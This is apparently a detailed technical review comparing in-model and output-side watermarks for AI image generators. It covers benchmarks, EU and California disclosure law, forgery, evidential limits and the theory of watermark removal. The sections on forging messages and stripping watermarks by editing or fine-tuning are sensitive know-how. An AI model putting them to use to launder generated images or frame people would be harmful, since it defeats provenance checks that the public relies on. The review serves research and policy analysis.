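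Each bit of a longer message is weaker even before further fine-tuning, because all the bits share a fixed total strength. With the marked model left unchanged, Wang recovered the complete message 94% of the time with 64 bits, 16% with 96 bits and 1% with 128 bits.

Compression and fine-tuning also affect image quality very differently. Pruning half of the whole model destroyed the message but raised FID by more than 80%, and rounding to two bits per weight nearly quadrupled FID. Fine-tuning at the higher rate weakened the message while lowering FID by about 3%, a slight improvement in image quality.

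### What the owner needs to read it

Wang compared the velocity watermark with a mark that the owner reads directly from the weights. The weight mark kept every bit through the same fine-tuning, but it depends on how the weights are arranged. When Wang reordered the network's internal channels without changing what the network does, the weight mark's bit accuracy fell to 55%, while the velocity message remained complete.

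The velocity message also passes to some copies. Wang trained new networks from random weights to imitate a marked model's velocities, and they all acquired the complete 32-bit message. A network trained only on 2,000 of the marked model's pictures never acquired the complete message, although 76% of its bits matched, compared with 52% for a network trained on unmarked pictures. Most of this difference disappeared when Wang corrected a slight overall colour shift in the training pictures.

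The finished pictures therefore contain too little of the message to identify their source. Like SleeperMark, this watermark can support a claim about who owns a model, but it doesn't label the images the model makes. An auditor also can't use it on a service that returns pictures but not velocities.

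## How do in-model watermarks compare with output-side watermarks, in tests and in practice?

Fine-tuning a generator doesn't weaken an output-side watermark. A company that runs its own generator can use one, but an owner who publishes the weights is limited to the robustness and image quality of an in-model watermark.

### The same design in pixels, latents and weights

Rebuffi and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. They trained DistSeal's latent watermarker and a pixel watermarker with the same message length, extractor design, simulated edits and training schedule. Both watermarkers are separate programs that a user can leave out. The table compares them with DistSeal's two in-model versions on bit accuracy, measured over 50,000 images per method, and on extra CPU time per image.

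| Watermark | Colour and blur | Geometric edits | JPEG | Combined edit | Average | FID | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-side, in the pixels | 99.9% | 94.7% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 97.8% | 10.84 | 63 ms |
| Separate program, in the latent | 98.1% | 91.6% | 99.2% | 84.3% | 95.2% | 11.42 | 3 ms |
| In the denoising network | 97.7% | 91.3% | 98.9% | 83.4% | 94.8% | 10.90 | None |
| In the decoder | 99.4% | 93.4% | 99.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 11.48 | None |

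The pixel watermarker does best after every kind of edit, but its lead is large only after the combined edit, when the average image has 1.7 wrong bits, compared with 5.5 for the marked decoder and 10.6 for the marked denoising network. All three averages are within the 13 wrong bits allowed for detection, but the denoising network's average exceeds the six allowed for identifying one recipient among 100,000. The gap between output-side and in-model watermarks therefore matters much more for identification than for detection.

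The gap was wider on the token-based autoregressive model, where the pixel watermarker averaged 97.3%, compared with 90.6% for a marked decoder and 89.1% for a marked generating network. Rounding a latent to the nearest token removes subtle changes, so a watermark in the generating network must be strong enough to change the tokens.

The pixel watermarker also changes the image least. Its PSNR is 43.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.7%, compared with 31.1 decibels and 2.8% for the latent watermarker. Rebuffi and colleagues consider this comparison misleading, because a small change to the latent can alter many pixels without making the picture look worse. The pixel watermarker and the marked denoising network have nearly equal FID scores. The score without a watermark was 10.66.

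In-model and latent watermarks are faster to embed than pixel watermarks. The latent watermarker is 20 times faster than the pixel one because it processes 8,192 numbers per image instead of 786,432. On the autoregressive model, whose latents are less compressed, it took 17 milliseconds compared with 41. An in-model watermark takes no extra time. But for a generator that needs two seconds per picture, 63 milliseconds would add only about 3%, and Google aims for a single-digit percentage with *SynthID-Image*. Google also expects detectors to run orders of magnitude more often than embedders, as platforms begin to check most of the images that people share. Rebuffi and colleagues use the same extractor design for both watermarkers, so putting the message in the weights does not make detection faster.

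### Results from 2023 and 2024

Earlier comparisons tested in-model watermarks against weaker output-side methods, but the in-model watermarks did not always perform better. HiDDeN, one of the four output-side methods in Fernandez and colleagues' 2023 test, had higher bit accuracy than Stable Signature after the combined edit, though without a whitened extractor.

In 2024, Feng and colleagues compared AquaLoRA with methods of all three kinds. The table shows the share of images detected at a false positive rate of one in a million, and its last column averages that share over the five ordinary edits. DwtDctSvd hides 64 bits in an image's frequency components, and RivaGAN uses a neural network to hide 32 bits. In the regeneration test, an unmarked diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes the noise.

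| Method | Where the watermark is | Colour | Crop | Blur | Noise | JPEG | Regeneration | Average without regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDctSvd | Output | 73% | 0.3% | 100% | 2% | 73% | 0.9% | 50% |
| RivaGAN | Output | 92% | 96% | 95% | 71% | 86% | 0.2% | 88% |
| Stable Signature | Decoder | 98% | 99% | 90% | 35% | 83% | 0.2% | 81% |
| Tree-Ring | Starting noise | 100% | 14% | 97% | 62% | 95% | 100% | 73% |
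| AquaLoRA | Denoising network | 94% | 92% | 99% | 96% | 99.8% | 78% | 96% |

Feng and colleagues' own averages cover seven tests, two of which are regeneration tests. The averages are 36% for DwtDctSvd, 63% for RivaGAN, 58% for Stable Signature, 81% for Tree-Ring and 91% for AquaLoRA. Without the two regeneration tests, Tree-Ring falls from second place to fourth. AquaLoRA comes first either way, but it would probably do worse if the tests included rotation or severe crops, its acknowledged weaknesses.

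RivaGAN's short message also puts it at a disadvantage. Its 32-bit message can have only two wrong bits and still pass, while the 48-bit messages of Stable Signature and AquaLoRA can have seven. RivaGAN dates from 2019 and DwtDctSvd from 2013, so neither shows what output-side watermarks can do now.

*SynthID-Image* reports a more recent benchmark of SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners and that hides 136 bits. Averaged over 30 kinds of edit, the detector found the watermark in 99.98% of images when the edits had random strengths, and in 99.7% when every edit was at its most severe. The next best method, Watermark Anything, reached 90.6% and 83.4%. The false positive rate was set at one in a thousand, a thousand times looser than in Feng and colleagues' test. The Google team measured false positives on real images instead of calculating them from the coin-toss formula, and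 measuring much lower rates takes far more images. Google tested only output-side methods, so the benchmark doesn't show how far SynthID-O is ahead of an in-model watermark.

### Why Tree-Ring needs a hosted model

The owner must run the diffusion model backwards to recover the starting noise and find Tree-Ring's pattern in it. This probably explains both extremes in Tree-Ring's row of the table. Regeneration keeps the picture's overall composition, which depends heavily on the starting noise, so the rings remain recoverable. Cropping and resizing move everything in the picture, so running the model backwards produces different noise.

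The method also needs a deterministic sampler, a denoising procedure that adds no new randomness. As Feng and colleagues point out, the owner therefore has to control how users generate images, usually by keeping the model behind an online service. Detection is also slower because it runs the model backwards for each image, whereas an extractor needs only one pass through a smaller network.

### How people judge the pictures

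Output-side watermarks barely change a picture's content. In Feng and colleagues' test, the DreamSim distance from the unmarked picture was 0.017 for DwtDctSvd and 0.023 for RivaGAN, about the same as for Stable Signature and less than an eighth of the distance for AquaLoRA or Tree-Ring. FID was between 23.3 and 24.9 for all five methods, compared with 24.3 without a watermark, so the watermarked pictures were about as realistic as the unmarked ones.

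The *SynthID-Image* team trusts automated measures like these only for rough comparisons. During development, team members saw marked and unmarked versions of the same picture side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The target was a success rate within ten percentage points of chance. For the published comparison, outside raters looked for artefacts in one picture at a time, with 10,000 ratings per method. One version each of TrustMark and Video Seal did well on the automated measures but poorly with the raters, who noticed small, obvious blemishes that the measures did not detect.

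A marked decoder can be compared side by side with the unmarked one, since both can work from the same latent. This test is less informative for a marked denoising network, which produces a somewhat different picture. The Google team also warns that watermarks added during generation may make a model's pictures less varied. Even methods that provably preserve the quality of each image can do this, and the team considers the loss very difficult to test for. The comparisons by Feng and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues rely mainly on automated measures, so the effect of in-model watermarks on image quality is less well established than their robustness.

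### Two watermarks in one picture

An owner may be able to use both kinds of watermark. For example, a company could build a service on a marked open-weight model and add its own output-side watermark to the images. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this combination by applying four output-side methods, one at a time, to images from their marked models and then reading the in-model message.

For the marked denoising network, average bit accuracy fell by 7 to 8 percentage points, whichever method they added. The average hides a large difference between edits:

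| Edit after adding the second watermark | Accuracy before | Drop | Wrong bits out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 0.5 to 1.2 points | About 1 |
| JPEG | 98.9% | 7.4 to 8.9 points | About 6 |
| Combined edit | 83.4% | 20.4 to 21.5 points | About 24 |

The two watermarks coexist well as long as nobody edits the picture. After JPEG compression, the in-model message is still good enough for detection but near the limit for identifying one recipient among 100,000. After the combined edit, the average image fails the detection test. The marked decoder behaved similarly, dropping about 7 points on average.

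On the autoregressive model, the second watermark lowered average accuracy only slightly, by less than one point for the generating network and at most 1.7 points for the decoder. Rebuffi and colleagues don't explain why the diffusion model did so much worse, so a developer combining two watermarks needs to test that pair, including with edited images.

### Changing the message and the model

The three kinds of watermark also differ in how much work the owner has to do after the first release.

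| | Output-side | Starting-noise | In-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving each image its own message | Free | Free, with methods that hold a message | Usually impossible, since each copy has one fixed message |
| Giving each recipient a message | Free, if the owner runs the software | Free, if the owner draws the noise | From under a second (WOUAF, OmniMark) to 100,000 training steps (DistSeal's denoising network) |
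| Moving to a new generator | The same software usually works | The owner needs a suitable sampler and must be able to reverse the new model | The owner has to train the watermark in again |
| Replacing a weak watermark | The owner updates the software | The owner changes the pattern | Only new releases can have the new watermark |
| What a user with the weights has to do to avoid it | Skip the software | Draw ordinary noise | Change the weights, replace the marked part or alter the images |

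Only the last row favours the in-model watermark, and it matters only if users have the weights.

### What large providers use

Google runs its generators on its own servers and uses an output-side watermark. According to *SynthID-Image*, the system marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. The paper's reasons for choosing an output-side watermark are mostly organisational. Google has many generators and replaces them often, so if each had its own watermark, a detector would have to check for all of them. With one output-side system, the same detector works for every generator, and the message can record which one made the picture.

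An output-side system also lets the watermarking team debug, update or turn off the watermark without changing a model or depending on the teams that build generators. But once the weights are public, users can turn the watermark off just as easily.

Google's team can improve its detector at any time, but pictures marked by old versions of the embedder stay in circulation, so the detector has to recognise the watermarks from every version. An owner who has published weights is in a harder position, because people may go on making new pictures with the old watermark for years.

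A provider that runs the generator can also store a compact numerical description of each picture and later search for near matches, an approach Google has explored. This can catch pictures that have lost their watermark, though storage is expensive and false matches become more common as the database grows. An owner who has published weights can't do this because they never see the generated pictures.

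Meta's researchers developed both Stable Signature and DistSeal, but the company's published deployment is also output-side. Rebuffi and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, describe output-side pixel watermarking as industry's "method of choice". They cite Google's paper and a 2025 article by Meta's engineers about watermarking video at scale as evidence.

### Open-weight models in use

IMATAG's optional set of watermarked decoders for SDXL-Turbo comes closest to a commercial in-model release. DistSeal and AquaLoRA are publicly available as research code.

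No widely used open-weight image generator appears to have an in-model watermark in its standard release. An owner could have added one without announcing it, since an extractor works best when few people know about it. But a secret watermark would not help journalists or platforms recognise generated pictures.

### The marking duty in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, the duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law,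 gave those systems the extra four months (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026).

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark their output, but a set of weights is a model, not a system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose AI models. A company that offers a finished image generator has to mark its output even if it uses an open-source licence, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover Article 50. It is less clear whether someone who publishes only weights has the same duty.

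The marking duty also doesn't apply to someone who downloads weights and makes pictures at home, because they aren't offering a system to anyone. Their pictures will be marked only if the weights or the accompanying software mark them. An in-model watermark would be most useful in this case, but Article 50(2) doesn't require one.

### What the code of practice adds

A voluntary code explains how providers can meet the duty. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the code is adequate. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026.

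An early draft of the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* came close to requiring in-model watermarks for open models, suggesting that open-weight models should have marks "encoded in the weights during training", according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *EU AI Act* (2025). The final version (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) only encourages model providers to add watermarks at the model level, and it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. Its term "model watermarking" is also broader than "in-model watermark", because it covers any watermark added while the model is generating, including one in the starting noise.

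The code normally requires signatories to mark images with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Metadata is a record attached to the file, and people can easily strip it out. It is even weaker for a downloaded model, because the user's own computer would have to hold the secret signing key. The code waives the requirement to protect the key where local use makes that impossible. Providers also have to prohibit users from deliberately removing the metadata, except that open-source providers only have to advise against it in their documentation.

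Signatories can use either an output-side or an in-model watermark. Three parts of the code are relevant to whether an in-model watermark would be good enough.

The code lists edits that marking should withstand, including noise, compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, mirroring, and printing followed by scanning. Stable Signature was weak against noise, and AquaLoRA was weak against rotation. But the code sets no minimum detection rate, and a provider's marking techniques are judged together, so one technique can make up for another's weakness.

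The list covers only changes to the picture and omits changes to the model, such as merging or fine-tuning, which are the main threat to a message in published weights.

Signatories also have to give the public a way to check images, normally free of charge. This only partly conflicts with keeping the extractor private, because the code lets a provider run the checker as an online service instead of publishing it. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest limiting the number of requests to make attacks harder. A provider that withdraws its own detector without replacing it has to give it to the authorities, so that they can still check older images. That would be especially useful for a message in weights, because the weights can remain in use after the company that published them has closed.

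A business that builds a service on another developer's model may rely on the model's watermark and the developer's test results, but it remains responsible for marking its own output. If it fine-tunes the denoising network and the message fades, it must mark the pictures another way. The obvious solution is to add an output-side watermark, which is simpler than checking an in-model one after every update. Under the code, such businesses therefore have little reason to prefer a message in the weights.

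By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their detectors work together. One option is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use. Under the code, the chosen solution must not weaken other watermarks in the picture. DistSeal's results suggest that this will need testing, since every output-side watermark that Rebuffi and colleagues added made the in-model message harder to read after editing.

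### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942, 2024) requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must identify the provider and the system and, as far as technically feasible, be very difficult to remove. The Act doesn't specify whether the disclosure should come from the model's weights or from separate software.

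The law requires a provider that licenses its generator to make licensees keep the disclosure working, and to revoke the licence of anyone it knows has disabled the disclosure. Assembly Bill 853, an amendment passed in 2025, extends the law to websites that offer a generator's code or weights for download. From January 2027, these sites must not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the required disclosures. However, revoking a licence or taking down a download doesn't disable the copies people already have.

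## What does a recovered message prove about an image?

Suppose Alice's extractor recovers recipient R's message from a picture of a politician accepting a bribe. Alice would have to rule out several other explanations before concluding that R faked the picture.

| What Alice has to establish | Other explanation | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| The match isn't luck | An unmarked image matched by chance | A strict threshold |
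| The message came from R's copy | Somebody forged it | A private extractor |
| R was using the copy | Somebody else had it | Records of who had access |
| The model invented the scene | R used the model to retouch a real photograph, or somebody altered R's picture later | The original photograph or an earlier version |

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out, because Alice can set the threshold so that almost no unmarked image passes. Finding the same message in twenty more pictures makes chance even less plausible, but it doesn't show who was using the model, since a thief with R's copy could have made all of them.

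### Forged messages

*MetaSeal* (2025) proposes tying a watermark to the content of its image. It considers attackers who forge watermarks to discredit an artist or a model developer by linking them to harmful or poor work, and others who forge them to sell fakes as a known creator's work.

Fernandez and colleagues warn that someone with Stable Signature's extractor could put another recipient's message on an ordinary image. Their removal test makes this plausible, because an attacker with the extractor could alter an image so that the extractor output a random message instead of the original. Their identification test produced no false accusations, but it didn't include forgeries.

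Keeping the extractor private may not be enough to prevent forgery. According to *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025), resisting forgers who have collected many marked samples is still an open problem. The paper's defence is to choose a secret key at random for each new item. An in-model watermark can't use this defence, because each copy of the model has one fixed message. Publishing the weights also lets a forger generate unlimited marked images.

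### Who should be able to check an image?

If Alice keeps the extractor private, a journalist has to send her the picture and trust her answer. R can't repeat the test that led to the accusation. Alice could even have made the picture herself, since she knows R's message and can produce another copy of the model that carries it. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) makes a similar point about a watermark in the starting noise, that a detection score convinces only people who trust the generator's owner.

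Publishing the extractor would let anyone repeat the test, but it would also give forgers the tool that Fernandez and colleagues warn about.

Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, looked for a watermark that survives ordinary edits, that anyone can check, and that nobody can forge without a secret key. They found no existing scheme with all three properties.

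The owner can digitally sign an image file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. However, the signature fails if even one pixel changes. Fairoze and colleagues therefore propose signing a compact numerical description of the image, which should stay about the same after cropping or compression. An output-side watermark hides the description and its signature in the image. Anyone can then extract both, verify the signature, and compare the hidden description with a new one calculated from the image. If the description and signature are copied onto a different image, the comparison should fail.

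Fairoze and colleagues prove that this works if the descriptions are reliable. But a forger can make current networks give matching descriptions to two different pictures, and so could reuse a valid signature. The researchers conclude that a practical version would need a major advance in deep learning. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (October 2026), a paper on text watermarks, still described such schemes as possible in principle but intractable in practice.

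Even a practical version wouldn't suit an in-model watermark, because the message in the weights is fixed and the signature has to be different for each picture. A downloaded model would also have to contain the secret key.

PP-Mark combines a starting-noise watermark with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the owner used a secret key to create the watermark without revealing the key. The proof examines 32 of 1,000 sampled positions in the noise. If a share f of the positions is wrong, the chance that all 32 look correct is at most

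(1 − f)³².

This probability is about one in four billion if half the positions are wrong, but 3% if only a tenth are. Ko and Kim estimate that making a proof takes 17 seconds.

The proof applies only to the exact pixels of one image. If a website compresses the image, viewers there can check only the detection score and have to trust the owner again. PP-Mark therefore helps most with original files from a hosted service.

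### CSGuard and starting-noise watermarks

Some starting-noise watermarks are easy to forge even when the detector is private. *CSGuard* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing methods against a forger who had a marked image and a different diffusion model, but no details of the watermark. The detectors accepted 91% to 100% of the forgeries as watermarked.

CSGuard, introduced in May 2026, is a watermark defence that builds on Gaussian Shading, which hides a message in the starting noise. CSGuard leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't protect a message embedded in the model, such as Stable Signature's.

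A forger with a similar model can estimate the starting noise from a finished picture, just as the detector does. CSGuard makes an accurate estimate depend on a secret matrix A, which is different for each user. At a chosen denoising step, the program multiplies A by the model's current estimate of the finished latent and saves the result as y. In each later step, it changes the new estimate z to

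z′ = z − A†(Az − y),

where A† is the pseudoinverse of A. This is the smallest change that makes Az′ equal y. The detector applies the same matrix when it works backwards to the noise, while a forger without the matrix gets a less accurate result. In the main test, the detector read 96% of the bits correctly in genuine pictures but only 70% in forged ones.

CSGuard reduced the share of successful forgeries from 100% to 28% and still detected every genuine picture. But the result depended heavily on the forger's model.

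| Model with CSGuard | Forger's model | Forgeries that passed |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | PixArt | 38% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 88% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 94% |

All the reported forgery rates are at or very near multiples of 1/32, so each test probably used only 32 forged pictures. The 28% would then be nine out of 32, and the true rate could be from about 16% to 45%. The failure against forgers with a closely related model is too large for the small sample to explain. This weakness, which Lai and colleagues acknowledge, is serious for published models because a forger can download the same model.

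### A message identifies a copy, not a person

Anyone with R's copy of an in-model watermarked generator can make pictures that carry R's message, even if they don't have the extractor or know that the watermark exists. If R is a company, any employee with access could have made the bribery picture. The message would also be the same if someone had stolen the weights in a break-in, if R had passed them to a friend, or if R had used them to run a public website where a customer typed the prompt.

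A recovered message may not identify a copy of the model if colluders have combined several copies. If Alice published one marked model for everyone, the message identifies only that release.

Customised models raise a similar problem. AquaLoRA's message stays readable when a user adds another style or character to a marked model, so an image that carries the message may show a character that the model's creator had nothing to do with.

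To link the copy to a person, Alice needs evidence from outside the picture, such as download records, server logs or the prompt. The message is still useful because it shows her whose records to ask for. She doesn't need this evidence just to label the picture as AI-generated, which is all the EU's marking duty requires.

### Real photographs with a message in them

A picture can contain R's message even if the scene is real. Stable Signature's decoder learns to embed its message by training on ordinary photographs, so it marks real photographs as readily as invented scenes.

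Fernandez and colleagues tested several uses that start from an existing image. The extractor read 98% of the bits correctly after the model enlarged small photographs, and 99% after it edited photographs according to a text prompt. The figure for edited photographs fell to 94% after a crop, a brightness change and JPEG compression. A newspaper that used a marked model to sharpen a genuine picture of the bribe would therefore publish an image that shows a real scene and carries a readable message.

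The extractor also can't show which part of a picture the model made. In the inpainting test, it still recovered most of the message when most of the picture kept its original pixels. If the extractor recovers a message from a photo of a politician holding an envelope of money, the model might have added the envelope, or only removed a lamp post behind him.

Somebody could also alter the picture after R made it. If R generated a harmless picture of the politician and someone else added a false caption, Alice would still find R's message, because added text hardly affects it. She wants the message to survive edits, so she can't use it to show that nobody has edited the picture. For text, *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* describes adding a second, fragile watermark that can reveal light edits.

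### Models trained on marked images

People also train new models on generated pictures. If a watermark passed to the new model, R's message could appear in pictures from a model that R had never used. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive. Radioactivity would help an owner show that someone had trained a model on their images, but it would make the source of a single picture less certain.

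In *Are Watermarks for Diffusion Models Radioactive?*, Dubiński, Meintz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a second diffusion model on watermarked images. None of the watermarks they tested carried over to the second model's images, where detection was no better than guessing.

In a later, more detailed paper, *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, the same four researchers (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) generated marked images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used them to fine-tune another latent diffusion model. Detection fell from 100% to 1% for the Stable Signature, Tree-Ring and PRC methods. The false positive rate was also 1%, so the detector did no better than chance. The result was the same after 800 passes over a single marked image.

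Meintz and colleagues give two reasons why the watermarks didn't carry over to the second model. One watermark, which its owner had added to the training images, disappeared when the model's encoder compressed them. They say the others survived compression, but the second model didn't learn them when it trained on the latents. For Stable Signature, the second reason is hard to reconcile with the finding by Fernandez and colleagues that an image can lose its message when it passes through the generator's original encoder and decoder. If the encoder had already removed the message, the second model would have had no message to learn.

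Other combinations did carry a watermark over. Meintz and colleagues found that Tree-Ring passed to a diffusion model that works directly on small images rather than on latents. Their own watermark for autoregressive models, WIAR, partly passed to a second model of the same type. Two of the four researchers also worked with another group on SERUM, which adds the same noise pattern to the starting noise of every image. *SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026) showed that this pattern does pass between latent diffusion models.

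| Watermark | Second model | Detected in first model's pictures | Detected in second model's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| Tree-Ring | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| Tree-Ring | Pixel diffusion | 100% | 80% |
| WIAR | Autoregressive, same type | 90% to 97% | 29% to 38% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained with a LoRA | 100% | 52% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 1.4, all weights trained | 100% | 77% |
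| SERUM | SANA, all weights trained | 100% | 97% |

All these rates are at a false positive rate of 1%, which is far too loose for accusing anyone.

SERUM's results show that latent diffusion models can pick up a watermark from generated images. DistSeal and AquaLoRA had already shown that a denoising network can learn a message contained in its training latents. Meintz and colleagues tested neither of these watermarks. AquaLoRA puts the same offset in every image, so it seems more likely than Stable Signature to carry over to a model trained on those images.

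Owners of photographs or artwork, by contrast, want a watermark that passes to any model trained on their images. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*, compared four such watermarks. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several ways on marked portraits, Pokémon pictures and paintings. DiffusionShield's detection accuracy was close to 100% throughout, even when only some of the training images were marked. SIREN's was 52% to 58%, little better than guessing. The other two ranged from near-perfect to useless, depending on the pictures and the kind of fine-tuning. The researchers also developed a way to remove these watermarks before training without harming the fine-tuned model.

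*HMARK* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts its message into features such as a person's apparent age or make-up, which a new model is likely to learn. It recovered 95% of the message bits from a model fine-tuned on 10,000 marked portraits. That model worked directly on pixels, so the test didn't cover the harder case of a latent diffusion model. The message had only eight bits, so a random message would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching all of them.

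Alice can therefore largely dismiss the possibility that R's message came from another model trained on R's pictures if the watermark is Stable Signature, but not if it is SERUM or a dataset watermark. If she wants to know whether someone trained a model on her own generator's pictures, she can learn almost nothing from the absence of a Stable Signature message.

### When the extractor finds no message

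A missing message is also weak evidence about a single picture, unless Alice knows what has happened to that picture. Kociszewski and colleagues tested Stable Signature at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column of the table gives the probability that a picture came from Alice's model when the detector found nothing, calculated from their detection rates and a 50% chance before the test.

| What happened to the picture | Marked pictures detected | Chance it is Alice's after a negative test |
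|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 91% | 8% |
| Random noise | 49% | 34% |
| Deliberate removal, average of seven tests | 1.2% | 50% |

A negative test almost rules out the marked model as the source of an unedited picture. It provides no evidence about the source if someone has deliberately removed the watermark, because the detector then flags marked and unmarked pictures about equally often. People usually see a disputed picture after it has passed through several websites and apps, and don't know whether or how it was edited.

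The calculation also assumes that the model still adds its message. R could have switched to a clean decoder or removed the message by fine-tuning, and the pictures would then contain no message. Even a reliable negative result would rule out only Alice's model, so it couldn't show that the bribery picture was a real photograph.

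## Can any in-model watermark resist a determined remover?

Several of the watermarks described so far have failed against deliberate removal, but each may have failed because of a weakness specific to its method. Two broader arguments suggest that no watermark can resist a determined remover. One is a theorem about individual outputs, and the other concerns removers who can train the model.

### The impossibility theorem

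Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker has two abilities:

- The attacker can tell whether an altered picture is still at least as good a response to the prompt.
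- The attacker can make random alterations that have a reasonable chance of preserving this quality, and enough of them could turn any good picture into any other.

The attacker doesn't need the extractor, the secret key or any knowledge of the method, and can work with weaker models than the one that made the picture.

The theorem measures quality against the prompt, not the original picture. Someone who asked for a red bicycle against a brick wall may be just as happy with a different bicycle. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of the good bicycle pictures. An attacker with both abilities can reach a good picture chosen independently of the owner's key, so the detector will almost never flag it.

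In the simplest version of the theorem, removal succeeds with a probability of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false positive rate. The factor of one half arises because this version assumes the second ability only for pictures of at least median quality. If the ability extends to worse pictures, the probability approaches 1 − ε. The number of alterations required is at most proportional to t/p, where p is the chance that an alteration preserves quality and t is the number of successful alterations needed to erase all trace of the starting picture. The theorem doesn't give a value of t for any real generator, so it doesn't show that removal takes little computation.

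Zhang and colleagues argue that the second ability comes almost automatically with watermarking. Watermarking is possible only when a prompt has many good outputs to choose from, and an attacker can choose from them too.

### Do the assumptions hold for pictures?

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough test of the assumptions, used text. After hundreds of edits, language models still correctly matched the edited text to one of two starting texts in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality had an F1 score of 77%, where 100% means no mistakes. Attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts on average, or about 10% after human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse.

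These averages cover 21 combinations of watermark and attack, and a determined attacker would pick the best attack. Against one of the three watermarks, the best attack still succeeded on 49% of texts after human review. A text can also lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin, so a very large t doesn't protect the owner much.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can connect all good outputs. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* one edit at a time would probably produce some incoherent stories along the way. This objection is weaker for pictures, because there is a good unmarked picture close to the marked one, so the attacker doesn't have to reach a completely different one. With Stable Signature, the original decoder makes this unmarked picture from the same latent, with a typical pixel difference of about 3%.

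A person can judge the quality of one picture at a glance, but judging large numbers of pictures requires an automatic judge. Automated measures missed blemishes that Google's raters noticed, and a general-purpose judge may also fail to detect when a customised model's character no longer looks right. But an attacker who wants one convincing fake doesn't need an automatic judge.

A remover can also alter a picture without spoiling it, though how much this helps erase the message depends on the watermark. For example, partial regeneration by an unmarked diffusion model erased Stable Signature's message far more often than AquaLoRA's. One mild alteration is therefore not always enough, but the theorem allows for many.

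Zhang and colleagues tested their own attack on Stable Signature. The average p-value, which is the chance that an unmarked picture would match the message at least as well, rose from 0.000006 to 0.059. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original pictures, with an average score of −0.088 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average p-value is hard to interpret, however, because it would also be 0.059 if 12% of the pictures had lost the message completely and the other 88% had kept it. Zhang and colleagues call the result preliminary because the attack used an unmarked image model that was not much weaker than the marked one.

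The theorem's assumptions therefore seem more plausible for pictures than for long texts, but this experiment doesn't establish how often removal succeeds.

### Training the message away

Someone who has the weights can try to remove the message once for all future pictures. The basic argument is that training can remove anything the model's usefulness doesn't depend on. When an owner adds a message to a finished model, the original is an unmarked model with very similar weights and about the same quality, so the model's usefulness can't depend on the message. The message is protected only by the attacker not knowing the original weights.

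Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, base a proof on the attacker's uncertainty about the original weights. Their watermark adds a small random number to each bias in a language model's last layer, which has n biases, one for every word or word fragment the model can produce. They assume that the attacker's best guess about the original biases is a normal distribution centred on the marked ones. Removing the watermark then takes a change nearly √n times as large as the one that added it, because an attacker who doesn't know which direction leads back to the original will mostly move the biases in irrelevant directions. A change that large would take the model far from the original and make its text worse.

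The proof for detection from text covers only attackers who change nothing but these biases. It also assumes that the attacker is uncertain of their original values, which may not hold in practice. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, point out that no prominent open language model has biases in that layer, so an attacker effectively knows that the original values were all zero and can disable the biases. *OpenMarkX* (2025) makes the same criticism and instead trains the whole generator, penalising loss of the watermark when the weights are changed in the direction most likely to erase it.

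Training data also reduces the attacker's uncertainty by showing what good output looks like. Christ and colleagues accept that no watermark can withstand someone who knows enough to train their own unmarked model. Most people who fine-tune image generators know much less, but they have some suitable pictures. A few hundred steps of ordinary style training erased AquaLoRA's message.

### Making removal cost more than it is worth

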